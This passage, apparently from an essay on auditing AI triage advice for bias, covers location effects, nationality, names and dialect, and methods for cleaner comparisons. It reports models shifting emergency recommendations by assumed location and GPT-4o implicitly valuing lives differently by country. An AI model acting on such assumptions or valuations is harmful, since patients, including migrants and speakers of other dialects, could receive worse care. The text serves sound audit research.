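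Misreading is an unlikely cause, because when Wong translated the Japanese version back into English, the model recommended the emergency room about as often as for the original English. The severity scores were also similar, so the difference seems to lie mainly in the recommended action rather than in the estimate of severity. But severity alone may not determine that action, as with the man's and the woman's headache.

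Location seems to explain much of the difference. Adding a sentence saying the patient was in the United States raised emergency recommendations by up to 76.7 percentage points for messages in other languages. Adding a Tokyo location to the English message lowered the rate from 30% to 6.7% (nine runs to two). Chance could produce a difference this large about 4% of the time.

A model may have good reason to consider location, because the same urgency could call for different advice in a country where patients can see a specialist the same day without going through an emergency department. But some Japanese speakers live in Chicago, and a model that assumes they are in Japan may give them the wrong advice. Asking where the patient is would be safer than guessing. The experiment covers one set of symptoms and one model, so nobody knows how common such errors are.

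None of this evidence tests nationality. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives differently depending on the country. The models were given no clinical criterion, so the results don't show how GPT-4o would allocate care under a rule based on severity or survival.

No published experiment appears to have found a similar pattern when the prompt gave such a criterion. Nor does any appear to have changed only a patient's nationality or migration status in a triage case. The epilepsy test by Bhansali and colleagues varied migration status only together with sex, job and appearance.

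A direct test could place every patient in the same hospital and state that each has lived in the same city for ten years and hasn't travelled recently, because changing a patient's nationality could otherwise change the risk of malaria or another infection. One set of cases would vary citizenship, and another would keep nationality fixed and vary legal residence. The auditor would ask the model for each patient's chance of survival in one conversation and who should get the last bed in another. If the model gave a citizen and an undocumented patient the same chance of survival but gave the citizen the bed, that would suggest a threshold gap.

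### Making the comparison cleaner

It is nearly impossible to change only the patient's group when using indirect cues. A first name can suggest class, age and religion as well as race. Suppose an audit compares Black names common among poorer families with white names common among richer ones, and finds a four-point gap in emergency recommendations. Class bias might explain some or all of the gap. That bias would still break a rule based only on severity, but it would also harm poor white patients, and the audit would miss that harm if it labelled the gap racial bias.

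Using many names for each group prevents one unusual name from deciding the result. *EQUITRIAGE* drew its names from pools based on national frequency data, and in Tonneau and colleagues' study, three lists with little overlap gave almost identical results. But using more names can't remove a feature that all the names in a group share. To control for shared features, the auditor can ask people to rate the race, class and age that each name suggests, then choose names that differ in perceived race but are similar in perceived class and age. The model should rate the names too, since its associations may differ from the raters'.

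Testing dialect as a cue requires changing the wording of the text itself. In one of Tonneau's examples, "I have had unexplained weight loss" becomes "I done had unexplained weight loss". In African American English, "done" usually marks something completed, so a careful reader might think the problem was over. A native speaker reviewed the study's translations, but a clinician who knows the dialect should also check that such versions describe the same illness.

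Even a perfect translation into another dialect changes many words, so the auditor needs several paraphrases in standard English for comparison. Suppose a model sends a patient to the emergency room in 60% of runs for the original message, about 50% for paraphrases in standard English, and 45% for versions in African American English. Comparing the African American English versions only with the original would suggest that dialect lowers the rate by 15 points, but about 10 of those points come from rewording.

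To find where the remaining gap arises, the auditor can ask the model for the risk and the action in separate conversations, as in the switching-point procedure, and in a third ask it to list the symptoms with their timing. If the lists differ between versions, the model has misread one of the messages. The auditor can also attach the same clinical summary to every version. If the gap then disappears, it probably arose because the model misunderstood some of the messages.

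Singh and colleagues had each model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical note and then answer from the note alone. This reduced the accuracy gap from 9.8 to 4.7 points, mostly because answers to the patient voices improved. Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking had reduced it only to 8.5. But the rewritten notes sometimes contained invented details, and a note that leaves out an emotional or unfamiliar phrase could lose a symptom the phrase described. A hospital that used this method would have to compare the notes with the original messages, separately for each language and dialect.
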